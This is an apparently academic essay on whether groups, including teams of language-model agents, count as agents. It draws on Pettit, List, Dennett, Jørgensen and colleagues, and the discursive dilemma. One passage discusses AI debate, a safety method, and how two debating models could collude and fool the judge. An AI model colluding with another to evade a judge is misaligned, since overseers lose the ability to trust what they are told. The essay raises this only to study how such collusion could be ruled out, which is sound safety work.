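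It matters here whether the coordinating agent makes the decisions or merely could. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal can stop the car at any time, but the learner is still driving. Similarly, a coordinating agent may be able to cancel any task but seldom do so. To find out, the engineer could instruct the coordinating agent to publish a version she knows is broken. If the reviewers reject it and it stays unpublished, the coordinating agent isn't dictating everything the team does. If it is published, the team's apparent concern for quality depended on the coordinating agent sharing that concern.

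### Engaging with a group

The tests so far involve observing the team and disturbing it. People usually deal with companies by complaining to them, accepting their promises, and demanding explanations when the promises are broken. A more demanding criterion of agency is whether a group can take part in such exchanges. It would have to notice when its statements or actions are inconsistent, make commitments, and answer for them afterwards.

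In 2014 Pettit argued that this is how we recognise group agents in the first place. On his view, we find out that a company is an agent by engaging with it, and don't need to postulate it as part of a theory that explains what people do. For example, a customer with no theory of the firm can get a refund by pointing to the company's own guarantee, because the company responds to the reason she gives. List makes a different argument, that we should believe in group agents because social science can't do without them.

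List uses Pettit's word "conversable" for agents we can reason with, for example by showing them that their behaviour conflicts with a principle they accept. We can't do this with a dog, though we can train it or put up a fence.

This criterion is difficult to apply to language-model agents because they produce fluent explanations and apologies whether or not they act on them. If a user points out that the release notes promise a missing feature, the coordinating agent will almost certainly reply politely. Whether the team has answered for the mistake depends on whether it corrects the notes or adds the feature, and whether it checks the notes next time.

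Whether a team keeps its commitments is a stricter test. Suppose the coordinating agent promises a user that future versions will still open old files. The engineer then restarts all six agents and gives them a task that would be much easier without support for old files. If the team keeps the support, or contacts the user to explain why it can't, the promise has bound the team. If the restarted agents drop the support without noticing that this breaks the promise, then one agent only produced a sentence that looked like a promise. A team could pass by recording its promises on the task board and having a reviewer check each change against them, much as a company relies on its contracts department.

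A group can hear an objection and reject it, so the engineer shouldn't expect the team to give in to every complaint. A team that reversed its position whenever a user objected would be responding to pressure, and its promises would be unreliable. The engineer could give the team good and bad objections in equally forceful language and see whether it can tell them apart.

### Responsibility and liability

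List also asks when a group or an AI system could bear moral responsibility. He starts with cases where individual responsibility seems to fall short of the harm, such as the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel, in which almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the legal proceedings held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. If only individuals can be responsible, such cases leave a "responsibility gap".

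AI systems could create similar gaps in responsibility. Suppose the release team publishes an update that erases thousands of people's files, even though the user made a reasonable request and the operator took every sensible precaution. On List's account, people are responsible for what the system did only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. If they all did so carefully, their combined responsibility may be less than we would assign to a person who had erased the files herself.

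The gap doesn't show that the team is responsible. A hurricane can destroy a town without anyone being to blame, and we don't then blame the hurricane. List says that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it meets three conditions:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
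- **Control.** It has the control needed to choose between its options.

The release team might meet the last two. It can learn what a change will do from its board and test results, and it can stop a release by vote. To meet the first, it would need to be able to recognise that erasing people's files is wrong even when no test forbids it, and to hold back the release for that reason. Companies use ethics committees and compliance departments for this. One might object that a company responds to moral reasons only because its human members do. List replies that it doesn't matter how the company responds, as long as it does, and that an AI system could respond through another mechanism.

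He then proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, or if its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. Where a moral machine isn't realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator must pay for any harm even if nobody was at fault.

The comment *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* rejects both halves of the rule. It argues that nobody may be able to build a moral machine, and that requiring one could keep useful systems off the market. A diagnostic system that made fewer mistakes than doctors would save lives even if it didn't understand right and wrong. Regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

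The comment's objection to strict liability is that it is unfair. The responsibility gap exists because the people involved are not fully responsible, so making one of them pay for everything assigns her more responsibility than she has. A no-fault insurance scheme could compensate victims of medical AI without doing this. List could answer that strict liability encourages owners to make their systems safer, which insurance might not do unless riskier systems cost more to insure. But this argument from incentives would hold even if the AI system were not an agent.

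The comment also questions the comparison between groups and AI. A company is made up of its members, some of whom have agreed to take legal responsibility for it. A single AI system has no such members. A group of AI agents does have members, but they have no money to pay compensation and have not agreed to anything in a way that a court would recognise. The people who could pay are outside the group, just as they are with a single system. So even if the release team is organised exactly like a company, it doesn't follow that we can hold it liable like one.

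### Is answerability part of agency?

The dispute about liability does not settle the question of agency. The comment challenges List's rule while granting, at least for the sake of argument, that groups and autonomous AI systems can act intentionally. One can consider the release team an agent and still think that only people should ever be held liable for what it does.

There is a good reason to treat answerability as a higher grade of agency rather than a minimum requirement. Dogs and crows pursue goals flexibly and learn from mistakes, but they can't make promises or justify what they have done. A definition that required answerability would exclude them, along with Pettit's robot. List likewise counts many animals as intentional agents but not as moral agents.

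Pettit's claim about engagement is compatible with this. We may usually discover that a company is an agent by talking to it, but we can discover that an animal is one by watching it. Engagement is also less reliable evidence of agency in a team of language models than in a company, because a single model can conduct the team's side of a conversation on its own.

Noticing inconsistency is the one part of answerability that may already be needed for reliable pursuit of goals. If the task board lists a file as deleted but also as needed for the next version, the team can't pursue its goal until something resolves the conflict. A group that combines its members' views by voting is especially likely to have such conflicts, so it may need a way to detect them in order to act reliably. A simple automatic check could do this without the team having to explain itself to anyone.

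A release team that passed every experiment in the table but couldn't keep a promise would then be an agent in roughly the way a dog is. People could use its goals to predict what it would do, but a user who wanted a guarantee would have to get it from the operator.

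## Modelling the group as one agent

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it works as designed, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess player who knows nothing about programming can predict that a computer won't take her knight, because it would lose a rook by doing so.

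Jørgensen and colleagues apply this idea to groups. The better the intentional stance predicts a group's joint actions, the more the group counts as a collective agent. The predictions also have to hold when someone intervenes, for example by changing what the members want. This requirement is similar to Pettit's tests of robustness, but it is mathematical, so one can sometimes prove that a group meets it.

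### From a stance to a definition

The definitions separate what happens on one occasion from the rules that produce it. In the release team, test results and votes are things that happen. The rules include how reliable the tests are and how the reviewers respond to a pass. An agent's context consists of all the rules except its own.

A utility function U gives every possible outcome a number, and higher numbers go to outcomes the agent prefers. A rule s is a best response in a context c if no other available rule s′ has a higher expected utility:

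E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c]

Something is an agent, relative to U, if it follows a best response in every context.

Suppose the release team's utility is 1 for publishing a working version, −9 for publishing a broken one and 0 for publishing nothing. If 95% of the versions that pass the tests work, publishing one has an average utility of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the best response is to publish. If someone swaps in worse tests, so that only 70% of passing versions work, the average falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, and the team should hold back even versions that pass. A team that kept publishing would not be an agent with this utility function, though it might be an agent with a different one.

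To treat six agents as one, we also need a way to get from a detailed model of the members to a simple model of the group. This is the job of a causal abstraction, which contains two translations. One, τ, translates outcomes, so that two approvals and a rejection become "the team approves". The other, ω, translates interventions, so that new instructions to the reviewers become a change in the team's utility. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

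P(τ(V) after i) = P(V* after ω(i))

Here V stands for the outcomes in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one. We should get the same probabilities whether we change the members and then summarise what happens, or summarise the change and apply it to a single agent. The abstraction is strong if every possible change to the simple model corresponds to some change to the members.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a theory in which a company and its employees are the same type of mathematical object. This definition meets that requirement because it applies the same standard of agency to the group and its members. He also wants the theory to describe beliefs and goals that one level has about another, such as a company's aim of making its staff more loyal. The basic definition includes goals but doesn't represent beliefs separately.

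### The utility that fits everything

Any system is an agent by this definition if we give it a constant utility. If every outcome is worth 5, every rule is tied for best, so whatever the system does is a best response. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face the same difficulty. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system might do.

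A constant utility never leads to a false prediction because it leads to none. Dennett makes the same point with the lectern he was speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but we would be choosing that belief and desire to fit what we already knew, which is that the lectern would stay put.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that follows different rules in at least two contexts:

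P(S | inputs, c) ≠ P(S | inputs, c′)

The lectern fails this condition. The release team meets it if it stops trusting a passing result once the tests become less reliable. But a team that publishes *more* readily when the tests become less reliable also meets it, because a utility function that values every outcome equally fits that team's behaviour too. So calling a group an agent is informative only if we name a utility function that some possible behaviour would contradict.

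### When the group's goal and the members' goals differ

Actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning, have two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's utility depends only on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's depends only on what the critic predicts, so neither part maximises reward.

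Suppose going left brings a reward 30% of the time and going right 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts this, and the actor goes right. If someone reverses the chances, the critic's predictions change and the actor goes left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, this match holds for every setting of the probabilities, and that the single agent is a strong abstraction of the pair.

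The proof settles a puzzle from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world differently. A standard check for incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, suggests that neither has a reason to manipulate the state of the world. Yet the pair does seem to have one, since the state determines the reward. The paper suggested modelling the pair as one agent but gave no argument that this was legitimate.

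However, the single-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it can account for the effects of changes to the world but not to the critic. If someone made the critic's predictions always favour going left, the pair would go left even when the reward was on the right, and a desire for reward would no longer explain its behaviour.

Members can also share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two coding agents each choose a file format, and both get utility 2 if they both use the new format, 1 if they both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. If both are using the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that chose for both would always pick the new format. An appendix by Jørgensen and colleagues uses this kind of case to show that whether the pair forms a single agent depends on how the members reason. If each assumes that the other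 will adapt to its choice, both pick the new format, and the pair can be a single agent.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Proposition 16 in the paper gives conditions under which a group cannot be a non-trivial agent. It assumes that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the model of the members, and adds two conditions:

- The translation τ never merges different values of the inputs to the group's decision. (Mathematically, it is injective on those inputs.)
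- Every member whose behaviour makes up the decision follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever the other rules are.

Under these conditions, we can't turn parts that never adapt into a group that adapts just by describing them together.

The first condition rules out mistaking a shift in the group's inputs for a shift in its policy. Suppose the reviewers always reject changes to the encryption code and approve everything else. In one month 10% of changes involve encryption, and in the next 50% do. An observer who doesn't record what each change involves will see approvals fall from 90% to 50% and may conclude that the team has become more cautious, although no reviewer's rule has changed.

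The proposition doesn't show that a group *is* an agent when its members do adapt. It is also awkward to apply to language models, because two descriptions of a model that both seem reasonable give different results. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. If we count everything it reads as input, it follows one fixed rule, and not even an individual member of the release team is a non-trivial agent. If we instead count what it has learned about the current project as part of its rule, it adapts, and the possibility of a non-trivial agent remains open.

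### Countries as agents

The paper's longest example treats countries as agents that decide how much to pollute. A country that emits q, in a world that emits Q in total, has the utility

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

A sets the benefit of polluting, B sets how fast that benefit tails off, and D sets the harm from the world's total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

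One country has A = 10 and another has A = 6, and both have B = 1 and D = 0.5. When each responds optimally to the other, total emissions are 4, and the first country emits 5 − 2 = 3 while the second emits 3 − 2 = 1. If a tax lowers the first country's A to 8, total emissions fall to 3.5, and the countries emit 2.25 and 1.25.

The second country pollutes more, although its preferences are the same, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower. An agent with this utility would respond the same way. A second country that always emitted 1 would have looked identical before the tax.

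| | First country emits | Second country emits |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tax, in either case | 3 | 1 |
| After the tax, if the second country is an agent | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| After the tax, if the second country always emits 1 | 2.33 | 1 |

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each citizen had personal values of A, B and D, and each country set its pollution by a vote. The interventions made individual citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learned to translate those changes into changes in each country's preferences. The researchers compared the results of the votes in 500 new cases with what five single agents would do. The baseline always predicted the outcome without any intervention.

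They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the third rule, a citizen chosen at random decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the agent model | Change in error |
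|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average differences between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries.

The first result was predictable. The sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting each country is exactly a single agent. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is more interesting because the mathematics did not guarantee a good fit.

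The poor fit for random dictators shows only that fitting this model produced no stable goal for the country that predicted its pollution. After each draw, the country still pursues a goal, because it acts exactly on the utility of the citizen picked as dictator. But the next draw may pick someone else, and the model had to give one prediction without data on who was picked. A model that predicted a spread of outcomes might have done better.

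In a comment on *Hierarchical Agency*, a reader gives another reason why random behaviour is hard to attribute to a group. If two agents each flip a coin to choose heads or tails, the pair's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the four possible outcomes. At least one outcome must be as good as that average, so no utility function makes flipping two coins the pair's uniquely best choice. Each agent's coin flip can still make sense individually, for instance if the agent believes the other's move depends on its own.

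### How much the translation explains

A good fit can also mislead, because the equation can reproduce any outputs if we choose each country's A freely. For example, if the second country always emits 1, we can lower its A from 6 to 5.33 after its neighbour is taxed, and the equation then gives exactly 2.33 and 1. We would be describing a country that cannot respond to anything as an agent whose taste for pollution happened to fall when its neighbour was taxed.

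The network in the simulation had this freedom, because it received the changes to every citizen in every country and could adjust each country's preferences in response. The low errors therefore show that the votes depended on the citizens' preferences in a regular way, but they are weaker evidence that the countries were agents. A stricter test would let a country's A depend only on its own citizens, change preferences elsewhere, and check whether the country responds as predicted. The researchers' preliminary step is closer to this test, because it estimates each country's response from cases where only other countries' citizens change.

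The same problem arises in other work on causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that a flexible enough translation can match nearly any neural network to any algorithm, even when the network cannot do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem with a similar conclusion. Roughly, if the translation is unrestricted, a network that gives the right answers on a task and loses almost no information between layers counts as implementing every algorithm for that task that is small enough to fit in the network.

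Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on ω and say that any others must come from the application. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests a sensible one, that the translation should work on cases beyond those used to fit it. The 500 new cases in the simulation partly test this, but they were of the same kind as the 1,000 used for training.

### Applying the test to language-model agents

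An appendix to the paper discusses language models but reports no experiments on them. Its main example is debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot false claims. The method depends on the two being real opponents. If they colluded, they would in effect be one agent with some goal other than the truth, and the judge might not notice. Results like Proposition 16 could give some assurance that the systems aren't colluding, though only for systems that meet the results' conditions.

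The definition of best response is also very strict for such systems. It requires the best rule for the situation as it really is, so a release team that published a broken version because its task board was out of date would count as failing to respond rationally. A team with a goal could still make that mistake. The framework allows looser standards, such as coming within some margin of the best response, and the appendix recommends these for agents that are only approximately rational. It also warns that the models describe agents whose strategies have settled, not agents that are still learning or cycling between strategies.

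An engineer could try the test on the release team by writing down a utility function that assigns values to working versions, broken versions and days of delay. She would fit those values to the releases that followed half of her interventions, then keep them fixed and predict the releases that followed the other half. She could then compare these predictions with those from a model of the coordinating agent alone. If that model predicts the releases just as well, she doesn't need a team-level goal to predict them.

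### Which goal, and under which description

Even a model that predicts a system's behaviour well may leave the system's goal uncertain. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask what a mouse wants when it heads for a piece of cheese in a maze. It might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop being hungry, and we can always define the goal more finely. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

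They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about larger systems, and they acknowledge that the classifier might be at fault, but it illustrates how networks can do the same task with very different weights.

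Uncertainty about goals matters less if we only need to choose between a few of them. "Publish versions that pass the tests" and "publish versions that work" lead to the same behaviour until the tests are wrong, so to tell them apart, the engineer can plant a bug that the tests miss but the reviewers can see. This can't exclude every finer goal, but it can exclude those that would change the group's behaviour in the situations she is worried about. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers are open about the assumptions.

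Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference, including where we draw the system's boundary, which causal variables we use, and what we count as meaningfully pursuing a goal and as adapting. For example, the release team checks its own work if we count the testing service as part of the team, and otherwise relies on someone else's checks.

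*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a fact can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true. The comparison is limited, because physics has exact rules for converting one frame into another, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically and leave open how to choose between them.

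Dennett takes a middle position. He holds that we are free to decide whether to treat something as an agent, but that how well doing so predicts its behaviour is an objective fact. Two accounts of what a system wants may sometimes predict its behaviour equally well, and he accepts that no further fact then settles which is right. On this view, the release team could be an agent if its boundary is drawn one way but not if it is drawn another way, and an engineer could discover this by experiment.

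### Whether prediction is enough

Dennett discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. The Martians would not need the intentional stance to make predictions, but Dennett argues that they would miss something real if they did not see people as agents. A stockbroker can order 500 shares in countless ways, with different words or finger movements, and the effect on the market will be much the same. Someone who tracked only the particles would not see what those orders have in common.

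This reply can also be used to defend group agents. An engineer who could predict every message in the release team might still miss that very different discussions all lead to holding back a broken version. If she can find that pattern only by treating the team as one agent, she has learned something about the team that she did not get from the separate messages.

Critics can accept that the pattern is real and still deny that it is enough for agency. *Explaining collective agency* objects to treating groups as black boxes and argues that an interpreter needs to know the members' own intentional states. For example, the members of a team might all privately aim to please the coordinating agent. Their joint behaviour might fit the goal of publishing working software for as long as the coordinating agent wanted that, but an observer who knew the members' aims would predict and explain what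 happened when the coordinating agent stopped wanting it.

Jørgensen and colleagues could answer that a change in what the coordinating agent wants is one more intervention, and that a good single-agent model has to predict its effects. That reply would deal with this example, but it would not persuade someone who thinks agency requires a particular kind of inner state, and they don't claim that it should. They offer rational, goal-directed behaviour as a starting point for a formal theory, and say there may be more to agency than that.

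## Group judgements that members reject

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group's beliefs can't always be a summary of what most of its members believe. Members who each hold consistent views may end up with a group judgement that most of them reject, and List and Pettit conclude that this judgement belongs to the group itself. This is their main argument against the view that a group that behaves like one agent may only be doing what most of its members think it should do, in which case a critic could say that the members are the only agents involved.

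### Three reviewers and two questions

Suppose the release team's three reviewers all accept the rule that the team should ship a version if and only if the tests pass and security is clear. One test fails only on some runs, so the reviewers can disagree about whether the version passes. They can also disagree about whether a security warning is a false alarm.

| | Do the tests pass? | Is security clear? | Should the team ship? |
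|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements are not. If the team votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it ships, although two of the three reviewers oppose shipping. If it votes directly on shipping, it holds the version back but can't tell the user what was wrong, because one majority thinks the tests pass and another thinks security is clear.

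With a third condition, such as complete documentation, the team could ship a version that every reviewer opposes. If each reviewer rejects a different condition, every condition still passes two to one.

The problem first attracted wide attention in law. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits Kornhauser and Sager with describing it in 1986, though Vacca had found one version in 1922 and Guilbaud another in 1952. In the usual example, three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because a group may have to choose between following its members on every question and holding consistent views.

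Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that declares purposes of its own. It can arise over several meetings. The release team might agree on Monday that the tests pass and on Tuesday that security is clear, then find on Wednesday that most reviewers don't want to ship. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups combine judgements, adds that we would hardly call a court or expert panel wise if its judgements were inconsistent, even if some of them were accurate.

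### The impossibility theorem

A better voting rule would not solve the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four conditions that each look reasonable, if the group has to judge connected propositions like the reviewers' three. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out the conditions, which in plain words are:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works whatever the members think, as long as each member has a consistent view on every question.
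- **Anonymity.** Every member's judgements count equally, so it doesn't matter which reviewer holds which views.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on each proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group reaches a judgement on every proposition, and its judgements are consistent with each other.

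We can prove the result for three members from the reviewers' votes. "The tests pass", "security is clear" and "don't ship" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group thinks both conditions hold but refuses to ship. If it rejects them, it must accept their opposites, so the group thinks that the tests fail, that security isn't clear, and that it should ship. Both sets of judgements break the rule that everyone accepts.

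If we drop anonymity, the only procedure that meets the other conditions is a dictatorship, in which one member's judgements always become the group's. Most groups would rather drop a different condition.

In a premise-based procedure, the team votes on the tests and on security, then uses the results to decide whether to ship. This gives up systematicity, because the reviewers' opinions on shipping no longer count.

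The team can vote on the questions one at a time in a fixed order, skipping any that its earlier answers have settled. The result is always consistent, but it can depend on the order.

| Order of questions | What the team concludes |
|---|---|
| Tests, security, shipping | The tests pass, security is clear, ship |
| Shipping, tests, security | Don't ship, the tests pass, security is not clear |
| Shipping, security, tests | Don't ship, security is clear, the tests fail |

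With the second order, the team has to record that security is not clear, although two of the three reviewers think it is.

**Feedback and revision.** The team takes a provisional vote, someone points out the conflict, and the reviewers discuss which of the three majority judgements to give up. They may change their own minds, or keep their opinions but accept a different judgement as the team's. Pettit considers such deliberation a plausible basis for group agency, since the group notices a conflict among its judgements and acts to resolve it.

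A group can also leave some questions unanswered. If the team accepted only what all three reviewers accept, it would never contradict itself, because each reviewer is consistent. But in this case it would have no view on the tests, security or shipping, and would need a default, such as holding the version back.

Similar problems arise with numerical estimates. Suppose three reviewers estimate how many hours a repair and its testing will take. The first estimates 1 hour for the repair and 5 for testing, the second 2 and 1, and the third 6 and 2, so their totals are 6, 3 and 8. The median is 2 hours for each task, but 6 for the total. Dietrich and List (2026) study such cases in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* and conclude that the median method, though imperfect, performs reasonably well overall. *How groups make good decisions*, an LMU news report on their work, describes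 one remedy, which is to combine judgements on the key questions and infer the rest. Here, the reviewers would add the median repair and testing times to get a total of 4 hours.

### Which procedure gets the right answer

The choice between procedures affects accuracy as well as consistency. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares them by assigning each member a competence, meaning the probability of judging any one premise correctly. If each reviewer is right about each condition 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, we can calculate how often the team would ship.

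| What is really the case | Ships if it votes on the conditions | Ships if it votes on shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 80% | 70% |
| Only one condition holds | 9% | 7% |
| Neither condition holds | 1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the conditions releases more good versions than voting directly on shipping, but also slightly more bad ones, so a team that makes medical software might prefer the direct vote. This difference gives the team's designers a reason to choose one procedure over the other, but it doesn't show whether the result is the judgement of a further agent.

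### Why List and Pettit see a group mind

If the team votes on the conditions, we can't work out its decision from the reviewers' opinions about shipping. Suppose reviewer 3 changes her mind on both conditions, and now thinks that the tests pass but security isn't clear. She and reviewer 2 still oppose shipping, and reviewer 1 still supports it. But the team now votes two to one that security isn't clear, so it holds back a version it would have shipped before she changed her mind.

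The decision still depends on the reviewers, because it can't change unless at least one of them changes some judgement. Philosophers call this supervenience. List and Pettit say that the group's attitudes supervene "holistically" on the members' attitudes, meaning on all of them together and not proposition by proposition. In a passage from their 2011 book, quoted in Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), they add that under the premise-based procedure the members' attitudes to the conclusion are neither sufficient nor necessary to determine the group's. The team could therefore ship without asking the reviewers whether it should.

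List and Pettit conclude that a rational group "has to develop a mind of its own". They compare this mind to a person's, which depends entirely on neurons, though nobody would try to understand it one neuron at a time. They don't mean that some extra force takes over the reviewers.

The dilemma alone can't show that a group is an agent. Using a spreadsheet to apply the premise-based rule to the opinions of three people who have never met would not make them an agent. The argument needs a group that meets the other conditions for agency. If the release team reliably pursues a goal and its judgements guide what it does, the dilemma rules out one reason for denying that the team is an agent, namely that its judgements are just those of its majority.

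### Moen's case for fiction

Moen accepts the theorem and agrees that a group's judgements can differ from its members', but he denies that the group is therefore in control of its judgements. Following Daniel Dennett, he holds that we should ascribe no more mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour, a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit also accept. So if the members' beliefs and desires explain what the group does, there is no reason to add a group mind.

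Individuals can control the outcome by choosing the questions. If the coordinating agent asks the reviewers only whether to ship, the team holds the version back. If it instead asks about the tests and security, then applies the rule, the team ships. An observer who knows which result the coordinating agent wanted can explain the decision without mentioning a group mind.

Ordinary members have some control as well, because they can vote strategically. Reviewer 2 thinks the tests pass but opposes shipping because of security. If she votes that the tests fail, that condition loses two to one and the version doesn't ship. Reviewer 3 could do the same by voting that the security condition fails. Moen infers that if both know the rule and vote honestly anyway, they care more about the team adopting their view of the tests or of security than about whether the version ships.

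He then points out that the members' preferences matter more than the procedure, at least in this example:

| | Reviewers 2 and 3 care most about a condition | Reviewers 2 and 3 care most about shipping |
|---|---|---|
| The team votes on the conditions | It ships | It holds the version |
| The team votes on shipping | It ships | It holds the version |

In the lower left result, Reviewer 2 can vote to ship even though she opposes shipping. The team can ship only if it accepts both conditions, so she has reason to vote this way if she cares most about having the team accept that the tests pass. Reviewer 3 can do the same for security. In both rows, the result follows from what the reviewers want.

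Results from voting theory suggest that opportunities to gain from a dishonest vote are common. Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every non-dictatorial voting procedure with three or more possible outcomes can sometimes reward a dishonest vote. Dietrich and List proved a related result for connected judgements in 2007. List and Pettit know about strategic voting but do not think it undermines their view.

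Moen also describes a case in which a group rejects something that every member believes. Suppose all three reviewers can see that the tests pass, but reviewers 2 and 3 think security is not clear and don't know how the others will vote on it. To be safe, both vote that the tests fail. The team then records a false judgement that none of its members holds. If we treat the team as one agent, it seems to have overlooked plain evidence. We can explain the mistake only by looking at what the two reviewers wanted. People make mistakes too, but usually because the evidence was hard to get, whereas here every member had it.

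### Pettit's answers and what remains in dispute

Pettit distinguishes three ways in which talk of group agents might be fiction, and rejects all three. As Moen reports them, they are:

- **An expressive fiction**, in which "the company believes" is a short way of saying what its members believe. Anthony Quinton held this view. Pettit can answer that when the team decides to ship against its reviewers' wishes, "the team thinks it should ship" doesn't report what most of them think.
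- **A pragmatic fiction**, in which a group speaks through an authorised person or body. Thomas Hobbes thought that where the body was an assembly, the voice of the majority could count as the voice of all. Pettit answers that a majority can contradict itself, so a group that has to act can't always rely on it.
- **A theoretical fiction**, in which we model a group as an agent to predict it, as scholars of international relations do with states. Pettit answers that, on Dennett's view of agency, a group that we can reliably interpret in this way is an agent, so nothing about the description is fictional.

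Moen can accept that the first two answers refute simple versions of the view. A group's judgement can be the result that the person who set the questions intended, or the best result that members could get under the procedure, rather than what members sincerely believe. He rejects the third answer because successful prediction doesn't show that we need the group-level description. The members' strategies might explain even a stable pattern of group judgements.

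Part of his explanation fits whatever a reviewer does, however, because an honest vote is taken to show that she cares about the conditions and a dishonest one that she cares about shipping. A constant utility would fit any vote in the same way. The explanation also assumes that she knows the rule and can guess how the others will vote, since she can't be using her vote to get the result she wants if she doesn't know what it will lead to.

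The two sides also disagree about where the procedure belongs. Moen treats it as part of the members' surroundings, like a road drivers must follow. A realist can treat it as part of how the group is organised, as the wiring of a brain is part of a person. Both can agree that the reviewers' preferences and the rule together produce the decision. In the example with three conditions, the team ships although no reviewer thinks it should. The judgement that it should ship then guides the coordinating agent, which publishes the release and writes release notes that depend on that judgement. On List's account, this is how a belief functions. Moen would say that an individual still takes each step for a reason.

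Spiegel objects that List and Pettit confuse a useful description with a thing that exists. She compares group agents to the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler to use than a description of every particle but can be reduced to such a description. She also thinks an inconsistent vote calls for a better procedure, not a new entity. Members can relax one of the theorem's conditions and agree to accept the result.

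The thermodynamic comparison may help realists, though. A gas has a real temperature, even though the motion of molecules explains it. If group agency were like temperature, it would be real even if we could reduce it to what members do. Moen rules this out by requiring that a real group agent explain something that facts about its members can't, and List and Pettit are open to this test because they rest their case on what individual-level explanations miss. A realist who dropped that requirement would lose the argument from the dilemma but could still defend group agents, for example by showing that people can reliably predict and reason with them.

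### Voting over samples from one model

A common way to hold a vote with a language model is to ask it the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, which sets randomness high so that the model's reasoning varies. This method can't reveal a discursive dilemma, because it counts only final answers. A dilemma could appear if the system also voted on the reasons, as the release team does.

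Suppose the three reviewers are samples from one model, with the same instructions and no contact. Let *a* be the chance that a sample thinks both conditions hold, *b* the chance that it thinks only the tests pass, and *c* the chance that it thinks only security is clear. Three samples produce the dilemma only if they give one answer of each kind, and they can do so in six orders:

P(dilemma) = 6abc

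If the model is confident, with a = 0.9 and b = c = 0.04, the dilemma arises less than 1% of the time. If it is unsure, with a = 0.4 and b = c = 0.3, the dilemma arises 21.6% of the time. In this second case, taking more samples makes the dilemma more likely, because the model will answer that the tests pass in about 70% of samples and that security is clear in about 70%, but that the team should ship in only about 40%. With 101 samples, the dilemma is about 98% likely.

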